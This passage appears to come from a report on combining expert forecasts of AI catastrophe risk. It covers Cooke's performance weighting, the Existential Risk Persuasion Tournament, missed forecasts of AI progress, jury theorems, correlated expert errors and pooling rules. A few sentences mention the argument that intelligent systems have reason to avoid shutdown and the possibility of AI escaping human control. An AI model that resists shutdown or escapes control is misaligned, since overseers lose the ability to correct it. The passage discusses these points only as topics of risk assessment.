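*D* = Σ *s*ᵢ × ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

*D* is 0 if the shares match the probabilities exactly. For a calibrated expert, 2*ND* approximately follows the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, so the analyst can look up how often bad luck alone would produce a mismatch at least this large. That probability is the calibration score:

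*C* = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2*ND*)

A score near 0 means that luck is a poor excuse for the expert's errors.

An expert could be well calibrated but useless by giving enormous ranges every time. The analyst therefore also fixes an overall span of plausible answers for each question and works out what fraction *r*ᵢ of that span each of the expert's four ranges covers. The informativeness score is

*I* = Σ *p*ᵢ × ln(*p*ᵢ / *r*ᵢ)

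averaged over the questions. It is higher when the expert puts more probability into a narrower range. The expert's weight is *C* × *I*, or zero if *C* is below a cut-off. The analyst then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

Suppose Mia and Tom each answer 20 seed questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Mia's three numbers are typically 30, 50 and 70, and Tom's are 40, 50 and 60.

| | Mia | Tom |
|---|---|---|
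| True values in each range (ideally 1, 9, 9, 1) | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 3, 7, 7, 3 |
| Mismatch *D* | 0 | 0.154 |
| Calibration *C* | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Informativeness *I* | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| *C* × *I* | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Share of the weight | 82% | 18% |

Tom's answers are twice as informative as Mia's, but six true values fell outside the intervals he was 90% sure of, when only two should have. His calibration score is a tenth of Mia's, so he gets a weight of 0.18 and she gets 0.82, despite his extra informativeness. If Mia gives a 5% chance that a flood will reach a town and Tom gives 20%, equal weights produce 12.5%, while Cooke's weights produce 0.82 × 5% + 0.18 × 20% = 7.7%.

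### Performance weights against equal weights

Cooke and others published results from 33 professional studies conducted since 2006, with 320 experts in all. Of the experts, 227 had calibration scores below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis, and half scored below 0.005. But 25 of the studies had at least one expert with an acceptable score. Weighting experts by their performance gave the best combination of calibration and informativeness in 26 studies. Averaging their probabilities with equal weights was best in 3, and averaging their quantiles with equal weights was best in 4.

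This comparison favors performance weights because the analysts used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the result. A fairer test uses some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to score the combined forecast. Researchers who tried every possible split found that performance weights still beat equal ones, though the performance-weighted forecasts were less well calibrated than in the first comparison. The advantage grew as the researchers used more questions to set the weights. Nearly all this evidence comes from people who use the method, but most other ways of combining expert judgments have less evidence to support them.

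In the few studies where experts rated one another, higher-rated experts tended to perform worse. Weighting experts by citation counts worked about as well as weighting them equally. These results suggest that colleagues are poor judges of who can state their uncertainty accurately, although Goldman suggested that a novice could identify experts from other experts' appraisals.

The classical model assumes that accuracy on the seed questions predicts accuracy on the target. But in one of Cooke's early studies, experts' performance on general-knowledge questions from an almanac did not predict their performance in their own field. Experienced experts did about as well as inexperienced ones on the almanac questions but much better on questions in their field. Analysts therefore take seed questions from the same field as the target.

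Experts' accuracy on questions about AI may not show how well they can judge the risk of AI catastrophe. The seed questions used to test a volcanologist's accuracy can concern the same volcano as the target question. Questions about AI test scores concern AI, but a catastrophe would also depend on whether people could control the systems and how governments would react. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) listed "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes" among the reasons why ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk. A few months later, the Forecasting Research Institute began a tournament that could test whether short-run accuracy predicts good long-run judgement.

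### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half domain experts, answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. The questions' deadlines ranged from a few years away to 2100.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers next merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated and forecast again. In the last stage, participants read another group's forecasts and reasons and could revise their own once more.

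According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers designed the process to reward both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They could not reward accuracy on questions about 2100, so they rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. The participants mostly failed to persuade each other about the largest risks.

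### The 38 resolved questions

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* highlights four about AI, on which progress was faster than both groups had expected.

| What AI systems achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
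| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better here, but not on green technology, where both they and the superforecasters overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

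In all these cases, the experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. AI experts may have understood something the superforecasters missed. But if experts tend to expect fast progress in their own field, they would also have been more accurate in a field that happened to advance quickly.

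Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The most accurate group scored only 0.18 standard deviations better than the least accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

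*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported an earlier survey of AI researchers, noted that crude extrapolation had outperformed political experts in a long-term study. It suggested that AI researchers might do better by using the steady trends in their own field and by combining their forecasts. Combining forecasts did help in the XPT, but individuals did not use trends well enough to beat a formula. Neither rule can replace experts on the question of extinction, though. A no-change rule would predict humanity's survival every year and be right every time until extinction occurred.

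The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accurate forecasters did not give consistently higher or lower estimates than inaccurate ones, so the comparison gave others no reason to raise or lower their own.

Short-run skill could still be relevant despite this result. With 169 participants, a correlation below about 0.15 is hard to distinguish from zero, and luck has a large effect on scores from only 38 questions. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as about 0.15. The scores also combined different subjects, so a participant who foresaw the progress in AI but misjudged the price of hydrogen would look average.

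The results show how much performance weights would depend on the choice of seed questions. Weights based on the four AI questions would have favoured the experts, who gave higher estimates of the risk of AI-caused extinction, while weights based on the hydrogen and carbon capture questions would have favoured the superforecasters and produced a lower estimate. The AI questions seem more relevant, but they measure how well people predict test scores, and nobody has shown that people who do this well are also better at predicting catastrophes.

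More XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Other forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters had also underestimated AI before the XPT. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, asked professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH and MMLU. They expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022, but it reached 68%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that AI experts underestimated progress more than the forecasters did, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters were furthest off. The 2026 review adds that machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the contest's second year, while superforecasters still guessed too low.

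A survey of forecasts for 2025 had better results. The website AI Digest recruited 421 people, mainly through X and its newsletter, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped score their forecasts. Most had some experience in AI, but few had worked in it for more than five years. Half expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

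| Benchmark | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters did worse on AI's effects in the world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and it was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. OpenAI rates the danger that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that it would raise this rating from "medium" to "high", and it did. This question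 bears more directly on catastrophic risk than any test score does, although the answer depended partly on how OpenAI applied its own rules.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted events in 2025 about as accurately as people who expected those machines later. As in the XPT, short-run accuracy did not help settle a disagreement about the longer run.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) lists later forecasts that were too low. In August 2025, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and is a member of the LEAP panel, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists expected. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. The median LEAP expert had expected 75% by 2030. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would have annualised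 revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

LEAP's fourth survey had a similar result. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to solve 33% of the hard programming problems in LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing in December 2025. However, the problem set was small. A reader pointed out that the model had solved 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had together solved 3.

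Good forecasters can underestimate AI capabilities even when they are watching for that mistake. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, works at METR, which rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that the best model in January 2026 succeeded about half the time at tasks of about five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. A model released in February scored about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range from 5 to 66, and by March Cotra expected more than 100 hours by December.

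Forecasters have also overestimated AI. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described a very rapid takeoff to superintelligence. In February 2026, two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. Todd thinks AI company leaders were also slightly too optimistic, but that most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

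Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Naam compared figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI with projections from METR's benchmark. The projected length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If Naam is right, forecasters who underestimated benchmark scores may have been closer to the truth about how much useful work AI can do.

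### AI and the Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous mathematical problems. In 2025 LEAP asked its panelists how likely AI was to solve one of them, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. Opinions varied widely, with the middle half of the answers running from 10% to 50% for 2030 and from 30% to 81% for 2040.

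On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof by an internal AI system that solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the one about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) included a version of the proof that a computer can check. The proof uses an outside force that many mathematicians find unnatural, but the official statement of the problem allows one, as Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*

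The question LEAP's experts answered depended on the prize rules, so the result does not necessarily mean they were badly wrong. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so. The solution must appear in a qualifying outlet, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. The superforecaster, Dan Mayland, therefore gave a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The institute took seven years to recognise the only earlier solution, of the Poincaré conjecture. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and called its evaluation process "deliberately unhurried".

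Mayland's 2% is therefore likely to get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004, even though AI solved a problem in 2026. The 20% for 2030 is also hard to interpret, because experts could reach it in different ways. One might see a 40% chance of an AI solution by 2028 and a 50% chance that the institute would then recognise it in time. Another might expect prompt recognition but see only a 20% chance of a solution.

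Other forecasts are harder to excuse. Todd reports that in a December 2024 AI Impacts survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem of this kind was about 2054. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that as late as summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year.

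### One surprise and a run of errors

An event with a 5% chance happens one time in twenty, so AI's success does not refute a forecast of 5%, but it is still evidence. If one forecaster gave 5% and another gave 50%, the second gave the outcome ten times the probability, and a listener should multiply the odds that the second was right rather than the first by ten. A listener who had good reason to trust the first forecaster could still trust them after this update.

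Surprises can also mislead if people remember only the forecasts that failed. If a forecaster rightly gives each of 100 events a 5% chance, about five will happen, and a list of only those five would make the forecaster look inaccurate. Todd's list includes some successes, but he chose the examples knowing the outcomes. The XPT and AI Digest forecasts are better evidence because the organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers.

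A run of errors in the same direction is different, because luck should push some outcomes up and others down. Suppose the superforecasters' probabilities for the four AI outcomes in the XPT were correct and the outcomes were independent. The chance of all four happening would have been

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

or about 1 in 32,000. For the experts' probabilities, the same calculation gives about 1 in 500.

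The four outcomes were not independent, because they all depended on the same advances in language models. But the probability of all four happening could not exceed that of the least likely one, so it was at most 2.3% by the superforecasters' figures and 8.6% by the experts'. Bias therefore explains the superforecasters' errors better than bad luck does. The evidence that the experts were biased is weaker and rests partly on similar errors in other contests.

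Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* says that people who give a 50% forecast for a date should be too early about as often as too late. Similarly, median forecasts of benchmark results should be too low about as often as too high. In the AI Digest survey, four of the five benchmark results were above the median forecast, but two of those four misses were tiny, and a fair coin would give at least four heads in five tosses 19% of the time. The group's benchmark forecasts therefore showed little sign of bias.

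Forecasts from the same period can also be wrong for the same reason. Todd says his early forecasts were too low mainly because he could not tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. That one mistake could lower a forecaster's answers to dozens of questions about the next two years. Misses by several groups between 2021 and 2026 are therefore better evidence of a lasting tendency than ten misses in one year, which may all come from a single surprise.

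Experts' forecasts can err in one direction for a long time and then start to err in the other. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, quotes the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. The site lists only forecasts that have failed or are still open, so it cannot show how common such optimism was. But a forecaster who had learned from those failures to expect slow progress would have done badly after 2020.

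### Whether to revise estimates of catastrophe upward

If experts underestimate AI progress and faster progress is more dangerous, their estimates of catastrophe may be too low. The figures from LEAP's ninth survey, in which the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress, show roughly how large the correction could be. Suppose an expert accepts both figures, puts the risk after moderate progress at 5%, and at first thinks slow progress 40% likely, moderate 40% and rapid 20%. The overall risk is

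0.40 × 2% + 0.40 × 5% + 0.20 × 10% = 4.8%

The expert then notices the run of underestimates and changes the three probabilities to 15%, 40% and 45%:

0.15 × 2% + 0.40 × 5% + 0.45 × 10% = 6.8%

The expert now considers rapid progress more than twice as likely, but their estimate of the risk has risen by less than half. Even if they were certain of rapid progress, that estimate would not exceed 10% unless they also came to see rapid progress as more dangerous.

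*The AI Risk Spectrum* gives a reason to do that. When capabilities arrive earlier than expected, safety measures are less likely to be ready. An expert who gave 10% for rapid progress may have assumed that governments and companies would see it coming. The record suggests that they would be surprised, and the expert may not have allowed for that in the 10%. The low forecast for OpenAI's weapons rating suggests that people can underestimate dangerous abilities as well as test scores.

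A broader argument is that forecasters who failed to imagine such fast progress might also fail to imagine how it could end badly. Superforecasters gave lower probabilities than experts to both AI progress and extinction caused by AI, and a habit of expecting little change could explain both. But this habit usually makes forecasts more accurate, and catastrophes are rare. If it were making people underestimate the risk, the more accurate XPT participants might have given higher estimates. They didn't, but this test was too weak to rule the argument out.

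One objection to any revision is that a catastrophe requires more than capability. Forecasters who misjudged FrontierMath scores were mostly right about employment and economic growth, and Naam's figures suggest that high scores overstate practical ability. AI could also become more capable and more useful without becoming more dangerous. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters had raised their forecasts of AI's societal impact by 2040 compared with the previous summer. Even so, 57.5% of the experts and 69.8% of the superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. Someone can expect a positive effect and still see a small chance of disaster, so these answers don't show that the panelists thought the risk had stayed the same.

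The surprises can also be reassuring. Someone who believed in 2022 that an AI able to solve a Millennium Prize problem would probably escape human control has since seen such an AI but no catastrophe. They should now think this level of ability is less dangerous than they had feared. How much less depends on how soon they expected disaster to follow. If they thought a dangerous system would take years to gain power, a few months without disaster are weak evidence of safety.

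These arguments support modestly raising estimates from people who had assumed slow progress and thought that speed adds to the danger, but not multiplying every expert's number by a fixed factor, because an expert may already have accounted for faster progress. The median among AI Impacts' respondents was 5% in 2023, before most of the surprises. LEAP's panelists answered in May and June 2026, after most of the surprises. They gave answers for both slow and rapid progress, so what they had learned about the pace of AI would mainly affect how likely they thought each scenario was.

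## When experts share the same errors

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and domain experts both thought four AI achievements were unlikely, and all four happened. A thousand more forecasters with the same outlook would probably have made the same mistake. Individual errors in a large survey should cancel out, with some guesses too high and others too low, but only if the errors are independent. Experts who share data, training, assumptions or incentives make correlated errors, and averaging more answers removes only part of these errors.

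### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet gave the classic argument for trusting large groups in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out for a group that votes between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem has two assumptions:

- **Competence:** everyone has the same probability of being right, and it is more than one half.
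- **Independence:** whether one person is right makes no difference to the probability that another is.

If each person is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent, the majority's probability of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. Suppose each person is right 60% of the time. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has a probability of 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. With 11 people the probability is 75%, and with 101 it is 98%.

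Condorcet's jury theorem has an implausible consequence for surveys. If the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey had voted on whether advanced AI is dangerous, and each independently had only a 55% chance of being right, the majority would be wrong less than once in a million such votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on jury theorems rejects the idea that huge groups are infallible, and suggests that theorems with this conclusion might be "arguments against their own premises".

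Experts' competence at predicting AI catastrophe is doubtful because nobody has a record of doing it. If 101 people judged independently and each was right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right about 2% of the time. Even if experts are competent, their errors may not be independent.

### How common causes break independence

A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but it doesn't make their votes independent. In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) imagine jurors who think better of a defendant when the sun is shining. If one juror votes "innocent", the day is more likely to be sunny, so the others are more likely to vote "innocent" too, even if the jurors never speak to one another.

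Experts who rely on the same evidence can make the same errors. If every witness in a trial lies, most jurors will probably reach the wrong verdict. Dietrich and List argue in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* that members of many expert panels likewise respond to one body of evidence. Adding experts to such a panel shows more clearly what the evidence suggests, but not whether it is misleading.

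Dietrich and Spiekermann replace Condorcet's independence assumption with a weaker one, that experts' opinions are independent once we hold fixed the truth and everything that influences more than one expert. They call a problem "easy" if these circumstances make each expert likely to be right, and "hard" if they make each expert likely to be wrong. In their simplest model, an expert who is right with probability *p* on easy problems is right with probability 1 − *p* on hard ones. The majority of a very large group is then almost always right on easy problems and almost always wrong on hard ones. As the group grows, the majority's reliability therefore approaches the probability that the problem is easy, and adding experts cannot raise it above that limit.

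Suppose 70% of problems are easy and *p* is 80%. A single expert is right 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62% of the time, and even an enormous panel is right only 70% of the time.

A majority vote of a large group can be less accurate than one expert. Suppose 60% of problems are easy, and experts are right 95% of the time on those and 40% of the time on hard ones. One expert is right 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 40% = 73% of the time. A majority vote of a very large group is right only 60% of the time, because on hard problems the experts who aren't misled by the evidence are always outvoted.

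Dietrich and Spiekermann give a reason to expect that most problems are easy. Someone who was usually wrong would eventually notice, and could then improve by reversing every opinion. But noticing requires feedback, and an expert on AI catastrophe could rely on misleading evidence for a whole career without finding out.

### The equivalent number of independent experts

When experts estimate a number, we can calculate how much their shared errors cost. Suppose *n* experts make errors that average zero and have variance *σ*² (the average squared error). Suppose also that the errors of any two experts have correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. To get the variance of the experts' average, we add up the *n* variances and the *n*(*n* − 1) covariances between pairs, each equal to *ρσ*², and divide by *n*²:

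Var(average) = [*nσ*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρσ*²] / *n*² = *σ*² × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] / *n*

The average of *m* independent experts would have a variance of *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts who would be as informative as the correlated panel:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

This formula comes from *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which describes the upper limits on precision as "remarkably low". As the number of experts (*n*) grows, the equivalent number of independent experts (*m*) approaches 1/*ρ*. If the AI Impacts respondents' errors had a correlation (*ρ*) of 0.2, all 2,778 respondents would carry as much information as about 5 independent experts (2,778 / (1 + 2,777 × 0.2)).

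| Number of experts | Equivalent number if *ρ* = 0.05 | If *ρ* = 0.2 | If *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 2,778 | 19.9 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The 0.2 correlation is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real value. But even at 0.01, which would be hard to detect, the 2,778 respondents would provide only as much information as about 97 independent ones.

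A survey's margin of error does not account for errors that experts share. If each expert is typically off by 10 percentage points, the average of 2,778 experts would typically be off by 0.2 points if their errors were independent, but by 4.5 points if their errors had a correlation of 0.2. The margin of error shows how well the respondents represent AI researchers as a group, which helps establish what researchers think but not how far they are from the truth.

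The formula also assumes that errors average zero. If every expert overestimates a risk by 3 percentage points, their average will be 3 points too high, no matter how many experts there are.

An organiser who can't make experts more accurate can still look for people who make different mistakes. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes a formula by the psychologist Robin Hogarth for how well a group's average tracks the truth. If two specialists' estimates each correlate 0.6 with the truth and 0.8 with each other, their average correlates 0.63 with the truth. Two less accurate people, whose estimates each correlate 0.5 with the truth but only 0.1 with each other, have a better average, at 0.67. A third machine-learning researcher may therefore add less to a panel than a historian of nuclear accidents who knows less about AI.

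### What experts on AI risk have in common

Experts' judgments can be correlated for well-known reasons. Broomell and Budescu cite earlier work on experts who use the same data, have similar training, read the same reports and discuss them openly. It is unknown how much each of these affects forecasts of AI catastrophe, but some likely common causes can push estimates up or down.

Many people who worry about AI have read the same arguments, such as the claim that almost any goal gives an intelligent system a reason to avoid being shut down. If that argument has a flaw, everyone it persuaded may be overestimating the risk. Sceptics also share arguments. Those in Field's survey, for example, tended to believe that people can turn off AIs that behave badly. If they are wrong, they are probably all underestimating the risk for the same reason.

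Experts also follow the same benchmarks. If Naam is right that benchmark scores exaggerate what AI can do in practice, people who rely on those scores may expect dangerous abilities too early. But if the benchmarks leave out an important ability, or companies keep their strongest systems private, outsiders may expect dangerous abilities too late.

Experts with similar training can make similar errors. Machine-learning researchers spend years solving technical problems, which may make them too confident that someone will solve the problem of controlling AI. This experience may also lead them to overestimate what an AI system could achieve through intelligence alone, given slow institutions and physical obstacles.

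Colleagues at an AI company see the same internal results and hear the same executives. They may overestimate the power of their own product, or underestimate its dangers because they want to keep building it. Foundations worried about catastrophe and companies building AI each select like-minded people, so funders can create shared errors even if nobody changes an answer to please them.

Opposite biases cancel only if they are the same size and the organiser gives each side the right weight. If members of one camp all put the risk at 30% and members of another all put it at 1%, the panel's average depends on how many of each the organiser invites. It is 15.5% with equal numbers from each camp and 6.8% with four sceptics for every worried member.

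### Measuring correlation before the event

The formula for the equivalent number requires the correlation between experts' errors, and measuring an error requires a known answer. Close agreement does not show that experts' errors are correlated, because accurate experts would also agree, all being close to the truth. Broomell and Budescu report correlations of 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, but these are correlations between experts' judgements rather than their errors.

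In *Wisdom or Madness*, Roger Cooke (2025) analysed 40 panels in which 698 experts answered 586 seed questions with known answers. For each expert's answer, Cooke recorded where the true value fell within the expert's probability distribution. If it fell at the 95th percentile, for example, the expert had guessed much too low. Two experts who guess too low on the same questions and too high on the same others will have correlated percentiles.

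The average correlation between experts was 0.39. At that correlation, a panel of 17, which was about the average size, would be equivalent to about 2.3 independent experts. This estimate is rough because the formula strictly applies to errors, not percentiles. The experts were less alike in whether their 90% ranges contained the true value, so they shared errors about the value itself more than errors about how uncertain to be.

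An organiser could do the same with seed questions about AI, but the correlation between experts' errors on those questions, like their accuracy, might not carry over to forecasts of catastrophe. A catastrophe would provide only one error per expert, which is too few to measure a correlation.

The spread of answers to the catastrophe question can't be used to estimate the correlation either. Shared errors shift all the answers in the same direction, so the expected variance of the answers around their own average is only *σ*²(1 − *ρ*). If a large panel's answers have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the experts might have independent errors of about 10 points each, which largely cancel out in the average. The same spread could also come from errors of about 14 points each with a correlation of 0.5, in which case the average is typically off by 10 points.

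Organisers can still look for common causes by asking experts which evidence and arguments affected their estimates most. If nearly everyone names the same argument, the panel's result is only as good as that argument. Organisers can also report the equivalent number of experts for several plausible correlations, as the table above does, instead of treating every respondent as independent.

A low correlation between experts' answers isn't always a good sign. In Broomell and Budescu's model, careless experts' answers are less correlated because they contain more random error. An organiser who recruited people just because they disagreed could end up with a diverse panel that knows very little.

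### Pooling five forecasts

After collecting forecasts, an organiser usually has to combine them into one number. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, identifies dependence between experts as the main difficulty. Each common pooling rule handles shared information differently.

Suppose five experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%.

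| Rule | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|
| Mean | 11.6% |
| Median | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised from 50% with a power of 1.5 | 1.5% |

The mean is appropriate if one expert has the right model of the world and nobody can tell which. If each of the five is equally likely to be that expert, the probability of catastrophe is 11.6%. But a single high forecast has a large effect on the mean, and here the 40% forecast contributes 8 of the 11.6 percentage points.

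Extreme answers cause even more trouble when experts estimate quantities with no upper limit. Cooke reports that, across 49 panels, averaging the experts' median estimates gave an average error 1,472 times the size of the true value. Combining their whole probability distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result reduced the average error to 3.8 times the true value.

The median prevents one extreme answer from dominating. If the expert who said 40% had said 99%, the median would still be 5%. This is sensible if extreme answers are usually mistakes, but it loses information if that expert had seen something the others had not.

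To calculate the geometric mean of odds, the organiser converts each probability to odds, multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back:

(0.0101 × 0.0204 × 0.0526 × 0.1111 × 0.6667)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0604

0.0604 / (1 + 0.0604) ≈ 5.7%

Since Bayes' rule multiplies odds, taking the geometric mean of the experts' odds amounts to averaging the strength of their evidence. This makes sense if they all have the same information but make random errors in weighing it. The result is very sensitive to forecasts near zero. If the lowest forecast were one in a million instead of 1%, the pooled forecast would fall from 5.7% to 0.9%, while the arithmetic mean would fall only from 11.6% to 11.4%.

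If five experts give the same forecast, all three rules return that forecast. This is right if the experts have the same information, but not if each has some information the others lack. Suppose two doctors start at 50% and each becomes 80% confident of a diagnosis after seeing a different, independent test. Each test multiplies the odds by 4, so together they raise the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. If both doctors saw the same test, the combined estimate should stay at 80%.

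Extremising moves the pooled forecast further from a starting point to account for experts having separate information. When the starting point is 50%, the organiser does this by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. In a simple model where experts have equally good evidence and their errors are normally distributed and equally correlated, the right power is the number of independent experts who would together be as informative as the group. For five experts, that is 5 if their errors are independent and 2.8 if the correlation between their errors, *ρ*, is 0.2.

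For a rare event, the choice of starting point can matter more than the experts' forecasts. Extremising usually moves the pooled forecast away from 50%, which pushes low forecasts towards zero. But if all five experts started at 1% before looking at their evidence, then most of them found reasons for greater concern, and extremising should push the pooled forecast up.

| Power | Result if everyone started at 50% | Result if everyone started at 1% |
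|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 1.5 | 1.5% | 13% |
| 2.8 | 0.04% | 59% |
| 5 | 0.00008% | 99% |

The bottom right figure follows from the assumptions, although it looks absurd. An expert who moved from 1% to 40% must have seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 66. The others' ratios are 1, 2, 5.2 and 11. If all this evidence is separate, the ratios multiply to about 7,600, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into 77 to 1. If the experts were all reacting to the same evidence, multiplying their ratios would count that evidence repeatedly.

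Organisers of forecasting tournaments can choose the power used to extremise forecasts by checking what would have worked on resolved questions. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophe, and experts rarely state their starting probabilities, so an extremised forecast of the risk would mostly reflect the organiser's assumptions. None of the four rules corrects a shared bias, and extremising makes it worse. If a flawed argument has doubled every expert's odds, extremising with a power of 2.8 makes the pooled odds about 7 times what they would have been without that argument.

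### Panels of language models

Language models make it possible to study shared errors in ways that would be impractical with people. A researcher can ask the same simulated expert a question hundreds of times, remove one piece of evidence, or change the underlying model. There is also demand for quick estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that regulators increasingly expect AI developers to assess catastrophic risks but leave the methods largely undefined, and a human Delphi study with three rounds typically takes three or four months.

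In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) ran Delphi exercises with language models as both the panelists and the mediator. They gave five copies of a model different personas, such as a malware specialist and a former intelligence analyst. Each copy received the same evidence and produced an estimate, a range and written reasons.

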